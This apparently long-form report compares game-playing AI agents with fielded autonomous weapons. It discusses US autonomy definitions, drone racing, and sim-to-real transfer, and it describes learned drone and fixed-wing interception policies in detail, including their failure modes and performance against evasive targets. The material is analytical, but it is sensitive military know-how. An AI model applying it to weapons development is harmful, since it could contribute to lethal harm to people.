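# How large is the gap between game-playing AI agents and fielded autonomous combat systems?

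## What is being compared, and how can the distance be measured?

A game-playing agent is an AI system that observes a game or simulator and chooses actions in it to reach a goal. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. People compare the two because some of the games are about combat. In August 2020, a software agent won all five of its simulated dogfights against an experienced F-16 pilot. But most of the partly autonomous weapons that armies now use in large numbers are cheap drones that a person flies most of the way and that steer themselves only at the end.

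This is partly because the agent and the drone do different jobs. Judging how different those jobs are requires some vocabulary and a way to grade evidence.

### Agents, policies and simulators

AlphaStar, which the AI company DeepMind built to play the strategy game StarCraft II, is a typical game-playing agent. It received information about the state of the match and returned orders for its units. The core of such an agent is its policy, the rule, usually a neural network, that turns its observations into its next action. A dogfighting policy might take in the aircraft's speed and height and the opponent's bearing, and output a stick and throttle position many times a second.

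Reinforcement learning means training a policy by trial and error on a numerical reward. A program learning the table-tennis game Pong might get +1 for each point it wins and −1 for each point it loses, and training makes the actions that tended to precede a win more likely. This takes an enormous number of errors, so most training happens in a simulator, software that computes how a world would respond to an action. A flight simulator, for example, uses the current stick position to compute where the aircraft will be a fraction of a second later. Simulated crashes do no damage, and engineers can run thousands of copies of the simulator at once.

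A policy trained in a simulator fits that simulator, including its mistakes. If the simulated motors respond instantly but the real ones lag slightly, a policy that flew perfectly in training may overcorrect and wobble on the real drone. Engineers call the loss of performance between the simulator and a real machine the sim-to-real gap.

The dogfighting agent of 2020 could do nothing but fight one other aircraft. A generalist agent can pursue many kinds of task in many environments, and developers usually build it on a large language or vision model. For example, one might play an unfamiliar video game from the screen image and a written instruction, then fill in a spreadsheet. News coverage tends to conflate narrow and generalist agents, although success by one kind is weak evidence about the other.

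### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Definitions are less clear for weapons. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which does research for the US Congress, notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 commentary in Just Security, argues that people routinely conflate even the narrower categories.

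The definition at the top of this section comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. Under it, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting here means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement.

The directive also has a category of semi-autonomous weapon systems, which engage only what an operator has selected. Their software may still find, track and identify possible targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer the weapon in, as long as a person chooses what to hit. An operator can make that choice by picking out one particular formation of tanks, but a weapon told only to find a certain model of tank is autonomous, because a type of target does not count as a specific group.

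The directive classifies weapons by who chooses the target. A drone that flies the last stretch on its own (terminal guidance) toward a truck a person has selected is semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its software. A warship's defensive gun can meet the definition of autonomous with decades-old radar logic and no machine learning, provided it selects and fires at incoming missiles by itself. Mines fall outside the directive altogether, even though a mine needs no operator to go off. The test is reasonable for a policy on the use of force but nearly useless as a measure of skill, since ranking weapons by legal category would put the old gun ahead of the drone.

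The definitions above date from January 2023, and an updated directive could change them. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue the update and required a review every year after that. The deadline fell on 3 September. An opinion piece from that week, the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate*, still treated the update as yet to come.

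In *Defining Autonomy*, written after the memorandum, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argue that the updated definition should cover the software that commands weapons as well as the weapons themselves. Programs that fuse sensor feeds, assign targets and direct many drones at once carry no explosive, but they could select and engage targets in the sense the directive describes. This proposal would widen the comparison considerably, because under that definition a generalist agent could be an autonomous weapon system without flying anything. A large language model is also easier to imagine running at a headquarters than on a small drone with little computing power.

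The public debate also uses two phrases that the directive does not define. A human is "in the loop" when a person must approve each engagement, and "on the loop" when the weapon can proceed by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. The directive's nearest equivalent to "on the loop" is the operator-supervised autonomous weapon system, whose operators can end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. "In the loop" corresponds only roughly to semi-autonomous, because the person who fires a homing missile has chosen the target but may have no control over what happens afterwards. Supervision is of little use if the engagement lasts three seconds or if jamming has cut the link.

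US policy does not require a human in the loop, though even officers have thought it did. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said policy required the military to keep a human in the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a commentary published before the policy was revised in 2023, called him "simply wrong". The revised policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and, for some autonomous weapons, approval by senior officials.

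### One mission, six functions

Much of the confusion comes from applying the word "autonomous" to a whole machine. CSIS writes in one passage of *Defining Autonomy* that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a single platform, and that Russia has come closest with a drone called the V2U. In a later passage, it writes that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems" in Ukraine. Both statements could be true of the same drone if it does most of a mission alone only in favourable conditions. But a reader can't tell from the label "fully autonomous" which parts of the job the machine does.

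It helps to split a combat mission into functions:

- **Navigate:** reach the area and keep track of position, with or without satellite signals.
- **Search:** scan the area until something of interest turns up.
- **Recognise:** work out what the thing is, and whose.
- **Decide:** choose whether to attack, and which of several candidates.
- **Engage:** carry out the attack, including any final steering.
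- **Return or resupply:** bring the machine home, or get a replacement charged, loaded and ready.

Crews already divide the work in roughly this way. According to CSIS, a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike mission uses three to six people to hit one target with one small drone: a pilot, an operator who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to attack. Software can take over one of these jobs without the others, so a drone can be autonomous in one function and rely on people for the rest.

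The table sets out who or what performs each function in three typical cases.

| Function | Strike drone with automatic final steering | Warship's defensive gun in automatic mode | Agent in a one-on-one simulated dogfight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate | Pilot, by remote control | Ship's crew | Software |
| Search | Pilot and sensor operator | Software, from radar | Nobody: the simulator supplies the opponent's position |
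| Recognise | People, sometimes with software suggestions | Software, from speed and course | Nobody: there is only one other aircraft |
| Decide | Commander | Software, while the crew can stop it | Nobody: fighting is the only task |
| Engage | Software | Software | Software |
| Return or resupply | Engineer readies the next drone | Crew reloads | Nobody: the fight ends and restarts |

Only the "engage" row has software in all three columns, and even there the tasks differ. Closing on a truck takes much simpler flying than out-turning a fighter. The dogfighting agent is the most impressive flyer of the three, but it has the fewest problems to solve because the contest removed the others.

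### Five stages of evidence

A claim that software "can do" one of these functions may be based on a simulator run or on two years of use in war. This report grades such evidence on its own five-stage scale, which has no official standing. The examples all concern one invented machine, a small interceptor drone designed to catch intruding drones.

1. **It works in a simulator.** The interceptor's software catches a simulated intruder in 97 runs out of 100.
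2. **It controls a real machine with supplied target data**, meaning that a simulator, data link or tracking system gives the software the target's position, so that its own sensors do not have to find it. A real interceptor catches a real drone above a field while the intruder radios its coordinates.
3. **It does so with its own sensors under test conditions.** The intruder's radio is off, and the interceptor has to find it by camera. The sky is clear and the intruder flies an oval that the test team drew up beforehand.
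4. **It passes realistic tests against an opponent free to resist.** The intruder now has a pilot who wants to get away, and who comes at dusk, ducks behind trees, jams the radio and releases a decoy.
5. **It is in regular combat use.** Front-line units launch the interceptor every week against real enemy drones.

Each step adds a new way to fail. The sim-to-real gap appears at stage 2. At stage 3, the machine must interpret its own noisy images. Stage 4 adds distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use, some of which an adversary causes on purpose. The Department of Defense similarly requires its tests to show that a weapon functions as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Stage 5 is stricter than the department's definition of fielding, which counts a weapon as fielded once it is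 available for operational use, even if no unit has fired it in combat.

A weapon need not pass through every stage. An engineer can write tracking rules by hand, test them on a range and send the result to the front, so a weapon can reach stage 5 without passing through stage 1. An army at war may also skip stage 4 and test the weapon in combat. Reaching stage 5 does not prove that a weapon works well. If a drone costs a few hundred dollars and the vehicle it hits costs millions, units will rationally keep launching drones that miss most of the time. Regular use shows that somebody finds the weapon worth having, but hit rates are separate evidence, which combatants seldom publish in a form anyone can check.

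Each stage rating applies to one function under stated conditions. An interceptor that units use every week over open farmland in summer might have only stage 3 evidence for snowy forest. The dogfighting agent of 2020 was at stage 1 for navigating and engaging, and had no stage for the other four functions because nobody had tested them.

### Why there are several gaps

Measuring the gap therefore means asking, for each function, how far agents of the game-playing kind have progressed through the five stages and how demanding a version of the function the stage 5 weapons perform. Learned policies could be close to fielded systems in flying and far behind in recognising targets. A fielded weapon can also be at stage 5 while performing a version of the task too easy to interest games researchers.

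Averaging the functions into one figure would be misleading, because a mission without people needs all of them to work. Suppose software handles the first five functions and succeeds at each 90% of the time, independently of the others. All five then succeed about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If the software instead succeeds 99% of the time at four of them but recognises targets correctly only half the time, the average is still 89%, but all five succeed only about 48% of the time. Having a person recognise the targets with 95% accuracy would raise that to about 91%, with no improvement in the software.

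## What can game-playing agents do, and what does the game supply?

### One game each

The agents that made games a standard test of AI each mastered a single game. In 2019 AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level in StarCraft II, a war game in which players build and command armies in real time while seeing only part of the map. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) lists it among the milestones of DeepMind's games research. Also in 2019, OpenAI Five, OpenAI's team of five agents for the battle game Dota 2, beat the reigning world champions.

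OpenAI Five and AlphaStar both learned mostly by self-play, reinforcement learning against copies of themselves. Self-play always provides an opponent of roughly the right strength, but it requires an enormous number of matches. By OpenAI's count, OpenAI Five played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota in ten months. Both agents received the state of the match as data from the game's software, so they did not have to interpret images.

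All that play made each program skilled at only one game. Scientific American described earlier reinforcement-learning programs as specialists that could not apply knowledge in new domains. Even the DeepMind program that learned 49 Atari games from raw pixels in 2015 needed separate training for each one.

### SIMA 2: one agent, many games

DeepMind's SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent) project aimed to build an agent that could play many games. SIMA 1, from March 2024, followed short instructions such as "climb the ladder" in a range of commercial games, using only the screen and a virtual keyboard and mouse. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that SIMA 1 did nearly as well on average in a game it had not trained on as an agent trained on that game.

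SIMA 2 followed in November 2025, with a full paper in December. Its core is Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast model from Google. According to the SIMA Team's *SIMA 2* (2025), the agent receives 720p video frames and an instruction in words, and it writes text that a simple program converts into key presses, clicks and mouse movements. It has no access to the game's internal state.

Most of the training data came from people playing in ten environments, seven of them commercial games. In some sessions one person gave live instructions while another carried them out, so the instructions came before the actions. Players don't narrate their thoughts, so a larger Gemini model generated matching reasoning and dialogue for a small set of good examples. The developers mixed in general, non-game data to keep the model from losing its ability to read and reason. Reinforcement learning came last, on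 tasks whose success a program could check. Mixing in the general data preserved most of the model's general ability, though its score on hard science questions still fell by about a fifth.

SIMA 2 completed 65% of its tasks in the training games, compared with 31% for SIMA 1 and 71% for people, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind’s SIMA 2 agent learns to think and act* (2025). The human score understates what people can do, because some tasks allowed only three seconds and experienced players lost time to inattention, lag and awkward controls. They did better when the SIMA Team removed the time limits.

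SIMA 2 faced a harder test in two unseen games, the Viking survival game ASKA and Minecraft. It beat SIMA 1 by more than ten percentage points in each. The Minecraft test had 50 kinds of task, of which SIMA 2 managed 26 and SIMA 1 managed two. People who had played other video games but not these succeeded on about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample from ASKA. The SIMA Team counted only their first attempts, because people are no longer new to a game after two or three tasks. The team concludes that the agent is approaching a newcomer's level, which is fair, but only as a comparison with first attempts.

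Capable language models lacked this competence without gameplay training. Flash-Lite succeeded on 3.2% of the training-environment tasks that a program could score, and the larger Gemini Pro succeeded on 7.0%.

SIMA 2 can also practise without people. One Gemini model proposes a task that seems achievable in the current state of the game. SIMA 2 attempts it, and another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. The developers then train the agent on the scored attempts and repeat the cycle. On a fixed set of ASKA tasks, SIMA 2's success rate rose from below 25% to 100%, and its average score passed that of experienced players. The same model scored both this test and the training attempts, so some of the gain could come from learning what that model scores highly. Stronger evidence comes from a separate test in which an agent that had practised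 on its own followed human instructions and built a shelter in ASKA within an hour, getting well beyond the original SIMA 2.

The team ran the same cycle in Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates explorable, photorealistic worlds from a text description or an image. After practising errands in generated cities, such as finding a lollipop in a candy store, SIMA 2 also improved on most of its tasks in generated natural landscapes. Robotics engineers could use this approach to produce many varied training worlds without building them. The tasks were mostly navigation, though, and Genie 3's worlds are plausible but their physics may be wrong.

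Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) reports that its agent struggles with very long tasks, precise low-level control and reliable visual understanding of complex 3D scenes. The agent also has a short memory, because a longer history would slow its responses.

### The strongest results of 2026

Agents have since made up much of their shortfall on long tasks. *NitroGen* (January 2026) describes a model that learned to copy players' actions from 40,000 hours of video covering more than 1,000 games. On unseen games, its success rate was up to 52% higher than that of models trained from scratch.

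The best result came at the start of December, when *Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) presented an agent that finished the main story of Cyberpunk 2077, a large open-world action game, in 23.7 hours using only screen pixels as input. The agent also finished Marvel's Spider-Man 2 in about 23 hours and completed Phantom Liberty, a Cyberpunk expansion that was not in its training data but shares its controls and most of its rules with the base game. It keeps 24 seconds of recent play in detail and a sparser record of the last several minutes. Zou reports that low-level control is no longer the main bottleneck and that the recurring failures now involve memory and learning on the spot.

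Lumine 2 acts every 200 milliseconds and runs on the same consumer graphics card as the game, according to Faisal's *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours* (2026). Of the 35 games in its evaluation, 14 were new to it. The release gives no success rates or retry counts for individual games. These are the most important figures missing for a comparison with weapons, though they matter little to a player who only needs to finish a game once.

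Large general-purpose models have completed games more slowly. In October, four agents running on Google's Gemini 4 took 27 hours to beat Minecraft, which means killing the Ender Dragon, without human help or game-specific modifications (Leong, *Google's Gemini AI Agents Beat Minecraft After 27 Hours*, 2026). They did it by writing 2,783 programs, and they died 605 times on the Easy setting, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours*. They spent about half the run on the dragon. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took 24 hours to complete Portal, a puzzle game that people usually finish in an evening or two (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*).

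Slow decisions do little harm in a puzzle game, and many tests remove the time pressure entirely. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a benchmark that pauses the game while the model computes its next action. Even with the pause, agents often make progress without reaching the objective.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ROAR*, built a simple shooting game and ran it in two versions. One waited until every model had chosen an action, and the other advanced every 40 milliseconds regardless. Gemini 3.1 Pro typically took 3.2 seconds to answer, during which the second version advanced about 80 steps. Its shooting accuracy was 0.82 in the first version and 0.23 in the second. On the single-player level, its score fell from 0.93 to 0.16, while a bot following a few hand-written rules scored 0.37 in both versions. The models were not the newest, and the researchers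 had switched off their extended reasoning, though switching it on would have made the answers slower still.

Lumine 2 avoids the problem by using a much smaller model. The SIMA Team tried combining the two approaches, with the slower Gemini Pro processing recent video and issuing instructions while SIMA 2 controlled the keyboard. This lets an agent both plan well and react quickly, as long as the plan doesn't go out of date between instructions.

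### What the game supplies

Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University, called real-time play from visual input alone "hard mode". NYU's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3* also quotes him as saying that the real world is "both harder and easier than video games". It is harder in large part because it lacks things that games supply to every player. Some agents have learned to play without some of those things.

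| The game supplies | Agents that depend on it | Agents that no longer do, or do so less |
|---|---|---|
| Free restarts | All | None |
| Millions of cheap trials | AlphaStar, OpenAI Five | Lumine 2 and SIMA 2, which learn largely from recorded play |
| Fixed rules | AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, for one game each | SIMA 2 and Lumine 2 can start on an unfamiliar game, but its rules then stay put |
| Clean images, or data in place of images | All | SIMA 2 and Lumine 2 do without the data, but still get clean images |
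| A known score | AlphaStar, OpenAI Five | SIMA 2, when another model scores its practice |
| No physical wear | All | None |
| An opponent bound by the same rules | All | None |

The most striking change is that agents now learn from far less gameplay. Lumine 2 learned from a little over 10,000 hours, or about fourteen months of continuous play, while OpenAI Five used 45,000 years. Lumine 2 could learn from so little because its developers started from a general model already trained extensively on images and language, and because huge numbers of people record themselves playing games. This approach isn't available for skills that few people practise on camera.

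Reading the screen is real progress because the agent has to find things for itself. Buddy, the testing agent in *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026), still works mainly from the game's internal state and requests a screenshot only when it needs one. But a game screen is much easier to interpret than a camera feed. The picture has no glare or mud on the lens, and it often includes a health bar, a map and a marker over the next objective. When SIMA 2 encountered a game with an unfamiliar suction tool, it worked out the controls from the words ABSORB and HOLD on the screen, the kind of hint game designers include to help players succeed.

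Moufarek and Bolton observe that the real world "doesn't come with scores and rule books", and give this as DeepMind's reason for moving from mastering single games to SIMA. An agent that learns by copying players needs no score, and when SIMA 2 practices, a model watching video provides a rough one. In combat, even a human observer may not know whether a burning truck was a decoy or whether its crew had already left, so a model's score for such footage would be uncertain for the same reasons.

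Every agent still depends on restarts. SIMA 2's test tasks began from saved checkpoints, and the Minecraft team could continue after 605 deaths because a dead character reappears. An army with cheap drones can also try again by launching another, but each attempt costs money, and the enemy has seen the previous one. A game character's legs also work as well in the twentieth hour as in the first, while a real motor heats up and its battery voltage drops.

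The opponent is the most artificial part of a game. In self-play it is a version of the agent itself, and in a story game it is usually a script. Both can act only through moves the game allows, so a StarCraft II player cannot jam the other player's keyboard or falsify what the monitor shows. Unusual opponents cause trouble even within the rules. Researchers beat superhuman Go programs with strange play that an ordinary strong player would never try.

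### Game combat and real combat

On the five-stage scale, all of this is stage 1 evidence, including the Genie 3 work, because it was done in simulation, however photorealistic. It is good stage 1 evidence of some general skills: following instructions, finding a way through an unfamiliar place, using tools, and pursuing a goal for a day without help. Two years ago, SIMA 1 was reliable only on short commands.

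There is much less evidence about fighting than the games' titles suggest. The SIMA Team's "combat" category includes hunting a deer and hunting a hog, and it was one of the areas where SIMA 2 remained well behind people. To catch a deer in Valheim, a player has to crouch, approach from downwind and strike quickly, and if the deer bolts, the player has to make split-second decisions during the chase. Lumine 2 must have won far more violent encounters, since finishing Cyberpunk 2077 requires getting past many armed enemies. But the studio tunes those enemies so that players can beat them, and an agent that loses can try the same fight again.

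Such fights also leave out most of what makes targeting difficult. The game typically marks who is hostile, and the story determines whether to attack. The agent mainly performs two of the six functions in a combat mission, navigating and engaging, and it engages by moving a cursor over a figure and clicking. Simulators that model an aircraft's physics in detail, like the one used for the 2020 dogfights, give better evidence of how well an agent could fly a real aircraft.

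The Minecraft run is probably the 2026 result most relevant to military work, if any of them is. Four agents pursued a single goal for more than a day, wrote their own software and kept going after hundreds of failures. That looks more like the work of a headquarters than of a weapon. A three-second delay ruined Gemini 3.1 Pro's aim in a simple shooting game, but staff officers often have minutes or hours to answer, so a model with that delay is quick enough for them.

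## How well do flight and navigation skills learned in simulation work on real machines?

Flying has moved from simulators to real machines more successfully than most skills. In April 2025, a small drone steered by a neural network that had learned to fly in a simulator beat three human world champions at a race in Abu Dhabi. Other transfers have gone much worse. The result depends on what the simulator got wrong and on whether the engineers prepared the policy for those errors.

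### What simulators get wrong

A simulator describes a drone with a few dozen numbers, such as its weight, drag and motor strength, and errors in some of these matter far more than errors in others. In *AirGym*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to hold a simulated four-rotor drone at a height of 1.5 metres, then changed the physics one item at a time without further training. They made the airframe 25% harder to rotate, slowed the motors, weakened the turning forces by a fifth and delayed the rotation readings by 20 milliseconds. Each time, the drone tilted about five or six degrees after a push and recovered, with almost no change in height. But when the throttle needed to hover was wrong by 20%, the drone settled 64 centimetres too low or 43 centimetres too high. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend calibrating the hover throttle first, though they tested only five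 errors, all in simulation.

Cameras add another kind of error. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the Abu Dhabi winner, developed by their team at Delft University of Technology. The team ran each of its racing networks 100 times in the simulator. The simulated lap times closely matched the real ones, but the crash rates did not. The simulator always gave the network an accurate position, whereas the real drone had to work out its position from camera images and sometimes got it wrong.

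Differences in timing between the simulator and the aircraft can also prevent a skill from transferring. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko, October 2026) describes a network trained to fly a small winged aircraft toward another one. In training, the network received fresh readings 40 to 50 times a second, but on early flights the aircraft's software delivered only 10 to 20. Matching the two rates was one of the key steps in making the controller work. The network also received a clock showing how long the chase had lasted. In the simulator, each chase ended before the clock reached a high value. In the air, the controller ran continuously while a pilot switched its authority on and off, so the clock went far outside the training range and the aircraft behaved unpredictably. The clock did not help the network fly, and the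 team removed it.

### How much a policy can lose

A standard result in reinforcement learning, the simulation lemma, limits the damage. Suppose a policy earns a reward between 0 and 1 at every step, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, the discount, which is slightly below 1. The highest possible total is then 1/(1 − γ), or 100 if γ is 0.99. Let ε be the simulator's error per step, meaning the most by which it can misjudge the probability of any outcome of the next step, in any situation. The policy's expected total on the real machine can fall short of its total in the simulator by at most

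γε / (1 − γ)²

At each step, reality departs from the simulation with probability at most ε. A departure can reduce the total reward by at most 1/(1 − γ), the most the policy could still collect. The discounted steps at which this can happen add up to γ/(1 − γ), and multiplying the three terms gives the bound.

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the policy may lose about 10 points out of 100. With ε = 0.01 it may lose 99, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. The bound gets weaker as the policy plans further ahead. The fixed-wing team used γ = 0.999 to encourage longer-term planning, and at that value the policy may lose 999 points out of 1,000 even with ε = 0.001.

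Real transfers often go much better than this bound, mainly because it assumes that every departure is a catastrophe. A drone that drifts ten centimetres measures the drift and steers back, so a small error at one step usually disappears over the next few. The simulator may also be badly wrong about situations the policy never enters, such as a spin, without affecting the score.

The definition of ε is also harsh, since it treats a small prediction error as a complete failure. *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz, 2026) compared a simulator with a real quadcopter step by step. The simulator's predictions of the drone's position a hundredth of a second ahead were typically off by about 9 millimetres horizontally and 3 vertically. A simulator that predicts one exact position and is always a few millimetres out has an ε of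 1, the worst possible value. Yet the quadcopter flew for 28 seconds without crashing under the policy trained in the simulator.

The bound still explains why an excellent simulator score does not guarantee good performance on a real machine. Small errors can add up over a long task, and they add up fastest when the machine cannot recover from a mistake.

### Narrowing the gap

The most common remedy is domain randomisation, which means varying the simulator's physics and images during training so that the real world looks like one more variation. Write ξ for one setting of the simulator (a certain weight, drag, delay and so on), p for the range of settings the engineers choose, and J(π, ξ) for the total reward that policy π expects under that setting. Training then looks for

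π* = arg max over π of E[J(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn from p

Domain randomization looks for the policy with the best average score across a range of simulators. The real machine needs only to fall within that range or close to it. On the Abu Dhabi drone's fastest lap, the measured forces sometimes fell outside the 30% band around the simulator's nominal values, but the drone still finished.

Huang and colleagues tested whether training with random pushes and random timing offsets helped a real quadcopter fly a figure-of-eight outdoors in a moderate breeze. The training cut relative tracking error by 41% at 1.6 metres per second and by about a quarter at 2.5, roughly jogging pace. The success rate rose from 0.3 to 0.6 at the lower speed and from 0.2 to 0.5 at the higher one, so the quadcopter still failed half the time at the higher speed.

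Randomisation makes policies slower, because a policy that must work on every drone in the range cannot push any one of them to its limit. The Delft team's most reliable network trained with variations of about 50% in nearly every setting. It succeeded on 38 of 43 flights and took about 23 seconds to finish the course. The fastest network trained on narrower ranges for several settings and finished in under 17 seconds. The team also changed the rewards, so randomisation explains only part of the difference.

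Engineers can also measure the real machine and correct the simulator. The fixed-wing team flew three test flights to estimate how its aircraft responds to the controls, and called the rough fit "good enough" because randomisation would cover the rest. After the interception flights, the team discovered a bug that had made turning about twice as hard in training as in reality. The policy had still worked, which shows some robustness, but the error was probably in the favourable direction, since a policy trained on harder turns should cope with easier ones. The opposite error could have been much more damaging.

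Measurements also have to be repeated. Every crash or repair could shift the Delft drone's camera by a degree or two, so the team would fly a lap with one of its safer networks, then adjust the assumed camera angle until the predicted gate outlines matched those in the video.

A third remedy is to learn the simulator's errors from data. The best-known example is Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich. Its developers flew it on a real track with a motion-capture system, a set of external cameras that measures position precisely. They fitted models to the differences between the simulator's predictions and the measurements, added those models to the simulator and continued training. This takes little real flying, but the corrections are specific to one drone in one hall, and the method needs the external cameras.

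All of these projects also avoid much of the image problem by giving the policy little of the image. In the Delft system, separate software finds the edges of the gates, and the control network gets only an estimate of where the drone is. Huang and colleagues made their forest-flying drone ignore everything more than 4.5 metres away, both in the simulator and among real trees, because the canopy looked too different from the training scenes. At 1.5 metres per second, this gave it about three seconds of warning.

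### Drone racing

Races provide the clearest record of progress because the task has hardly changed. At academic competitions between 2016 and 2019, the speed of the best autonomous drones rose from 0.6 to 2.5 metres per second. In 2019 the Delft team won a better-funded series with a peak speed of 9.2 metres per second. Swift reached about 22 metres per second in 2022, and its developers reported in Nature in 2023 that it had won 15 of 25 races against three champion pilots. Eight of its ten defeats came from collisions, four with the opponent and four with a gate.

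Swift carried its own sensors in those races, but it won in a controlled laboratory (DeGeurin, 2026, *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*). The Abu Dhabi organisers removed that advantage. They built the drones, laid out 11 gates in a 100-metre hall, and banned motion capture and precise measurement of the track. Each drone had one ordinary camera and a motion sensor. The Delft network sent commands straight to the motors 500 times a second, and the drone reached 100 kilometres an hour.

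The knockout results are weaker evidence of the Delft drone's speed than they appear, because the organisers' table gives no finishing time for any of the three champions in their heats against it, and none for either side in the final. The recorded times are more informative. The drone's fastest run took 16.56 seconds, while the two champions who posted times in other heats had bests of 19.71 and 20.74 seconds.

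The same drone was far slower when run by another team, which reached the podium in several categories. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) reports that team's top speeds as 43 kilometres an hour in the main time trial and 59 in the drag race. Delft's result shows what an excellent team can do, and a military buyer should not expect the same from a typical supplier. *On Your Own* (2025) helps to separate flying skill from sensing. Its drone outperformed professional pilots in an arena with external instruments, but was only "competitive" with a champion in an arena without them.

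The Delft system has two weaknesses that matter outside racing. It relies on a map of the gates, and its vision software is tuned to their square shape. It also cannot detect other drones, whereas a human pilot looks for other aircraft without special training. In the race with four AI drones on the track at once, it caught up with a slower one, flew into it and finished third.

In a newer contest, the defence company Anduril's AI Grand Prix, every team flies the same drone, with a single camera and no satellite navigation, and is not told exactly where the gates will be. According to Brejlová's *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších* (roughly "From thousands of teams to the top ten"), 3,000 teams entered in 2026. Fifteen advanced through two simulator rounds to a semi-final with real drones in California. One of them flew its drone into the frame of the first gate at full speed. The Czech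 team Remānguys found each gate, flew carefully through it and only then searched for the next. It broke two of its four drones and finished ninth, which qualified it for the final in Ohio.

At least some of the top teams, out of 3,000 in the simulator, crashed or moved very slowly on their first real course. Reaching champion speed still depends heavily on knowing the course.

### Chasing something that moves

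Unlike a gate, another aircraft can dodge. Gavin and colleagues trained two policies against each other in the simulator, one flying a pursuer with a net and the other an evader with identical abilities. Each improved by exploiting the other's current behavior, much as the StarCraft and Dota agents did in self-play. Training took about an hour and a half on one computer.

In a March 2026 flight test, a quadcopter pursued a simulated evader in an 8 × 8 × 5 metre indoor arena. Motion capture tracked the quadcopter 200 times a second, and the policy ran on the ground and sent commands by radio. The quadcopter caught the evader seven times in 28 seconds. One short flight is not enough to estimate a catch rate, and the quadcopter did not have to find the target, but the control skills clearly transferred from simulation without domain randomisation. The team had based its simulator on real flight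 data, which may have helped, as may the small, windless hall.

More worryingly, the learned pursuer did poorly in simulation against a target that hovered. The team ran 10,000 chases for each pairing of pursuer and evader. In a 40-metre arena, the learned pursuer caught the learned evader 66.5% of the time, compared with 24.6% for a simple rule that flies straight at the target. Against a hovering evader, the simple rule succeeded every time and the learned pursuer only 20.7% of the time. Its training partner had always fled, so it had hardly ever met a target that stayed put. An opponent would not need to be clever to exploit this weakness, which also let unusual play defeat the superhuman Go programs.

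The fixed-wing team moved its chases outdoors. It was motivated by the Shahed, a long-range attack drone that flies too high and too far for small quadcopter interceptors to reach easily. The whole system was initially hard to test because the aircraft struggled to keep a real moving target in view while the learned policy was flying, and the detection software often lost the target's thin silhouette against a cluttered background. A chase could therefore have failed because of either the flying or the target detection.

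To test the network's flying without detection errors, the team gave the aircraft virtual targets. Software drew a box on the camera image where a target at chosen coordinates would appear, so the network received perfect detections while flying in real wind. The aircraft passed through the position of a stationary target in five of six attempts. When the virtual target moved along an oval at 8 metres per second, the aircraft came within 3 metres in four of eight attempts. It missed narrowly in two and steered away in the other two, probably because its estimate of the target's position was wrong.

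The team then tested the interceptor against a real aircraft, which flew a rectangle at 90 metres while its pilot added evasive turns. A person pointed the interceptor at the aircraft, checked that the camera had detected something and switched on the network. In the first of six chases, the detection software had locked onto a bird or a different aircraft, and the people watching the feed made the same mistake. The team counted three chases as interceptions, and in each of them both pilots took over to avoid a collision. In one of these, the interceptor lost sight of the target for 1.7 seconds but still caught up with it.

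| Target | Who or what located it | Attempts | Counted as intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual, stationary | Software, from known coordinates | 6 | 5 |
| Virtual, moving | Software, from known coordinates | 8 | 4 |
| Real, taking evasive turns | The interceptor's camera, after a person aimed it | 6 | 3 |

The last row is less certain than the others. The target's flight recorder failed 17 seconds after launch, so the team estimated the distances from video, at 3.3, 6.0 and 8.1 metres. The real distances were probably shorter, since in two cases the aircraft came closer after the frame the team measured. Still, all three estimates exceed the 3 metres the team had required for a moving virtual target. Because the pilots broke off, the result is hard to judge either way.

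The target was also easier to intercept than a Shahed. The team assumed it flew at about 15 metres per second (54 kilometres an hour), and put the speed of Shahed-type drones above 250 kilometres an hour. The interceptor's top speed was roughly 144 kilometres an hour, so it could not catch a Shahed from behind.

It is also unclear whether learning was necessary. In simulation, the network intercepted fast-turning targets 78% of the time, against 62% and 54% for two classical steering rules. Against a target flying straight at 20 metres per second, one of those rules succeeded 91.8% of the time and the network only 70.2%. The team flew only the network, so there is no comparison with the classical rules in real flight.

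### Moving a policy to a different aircraft

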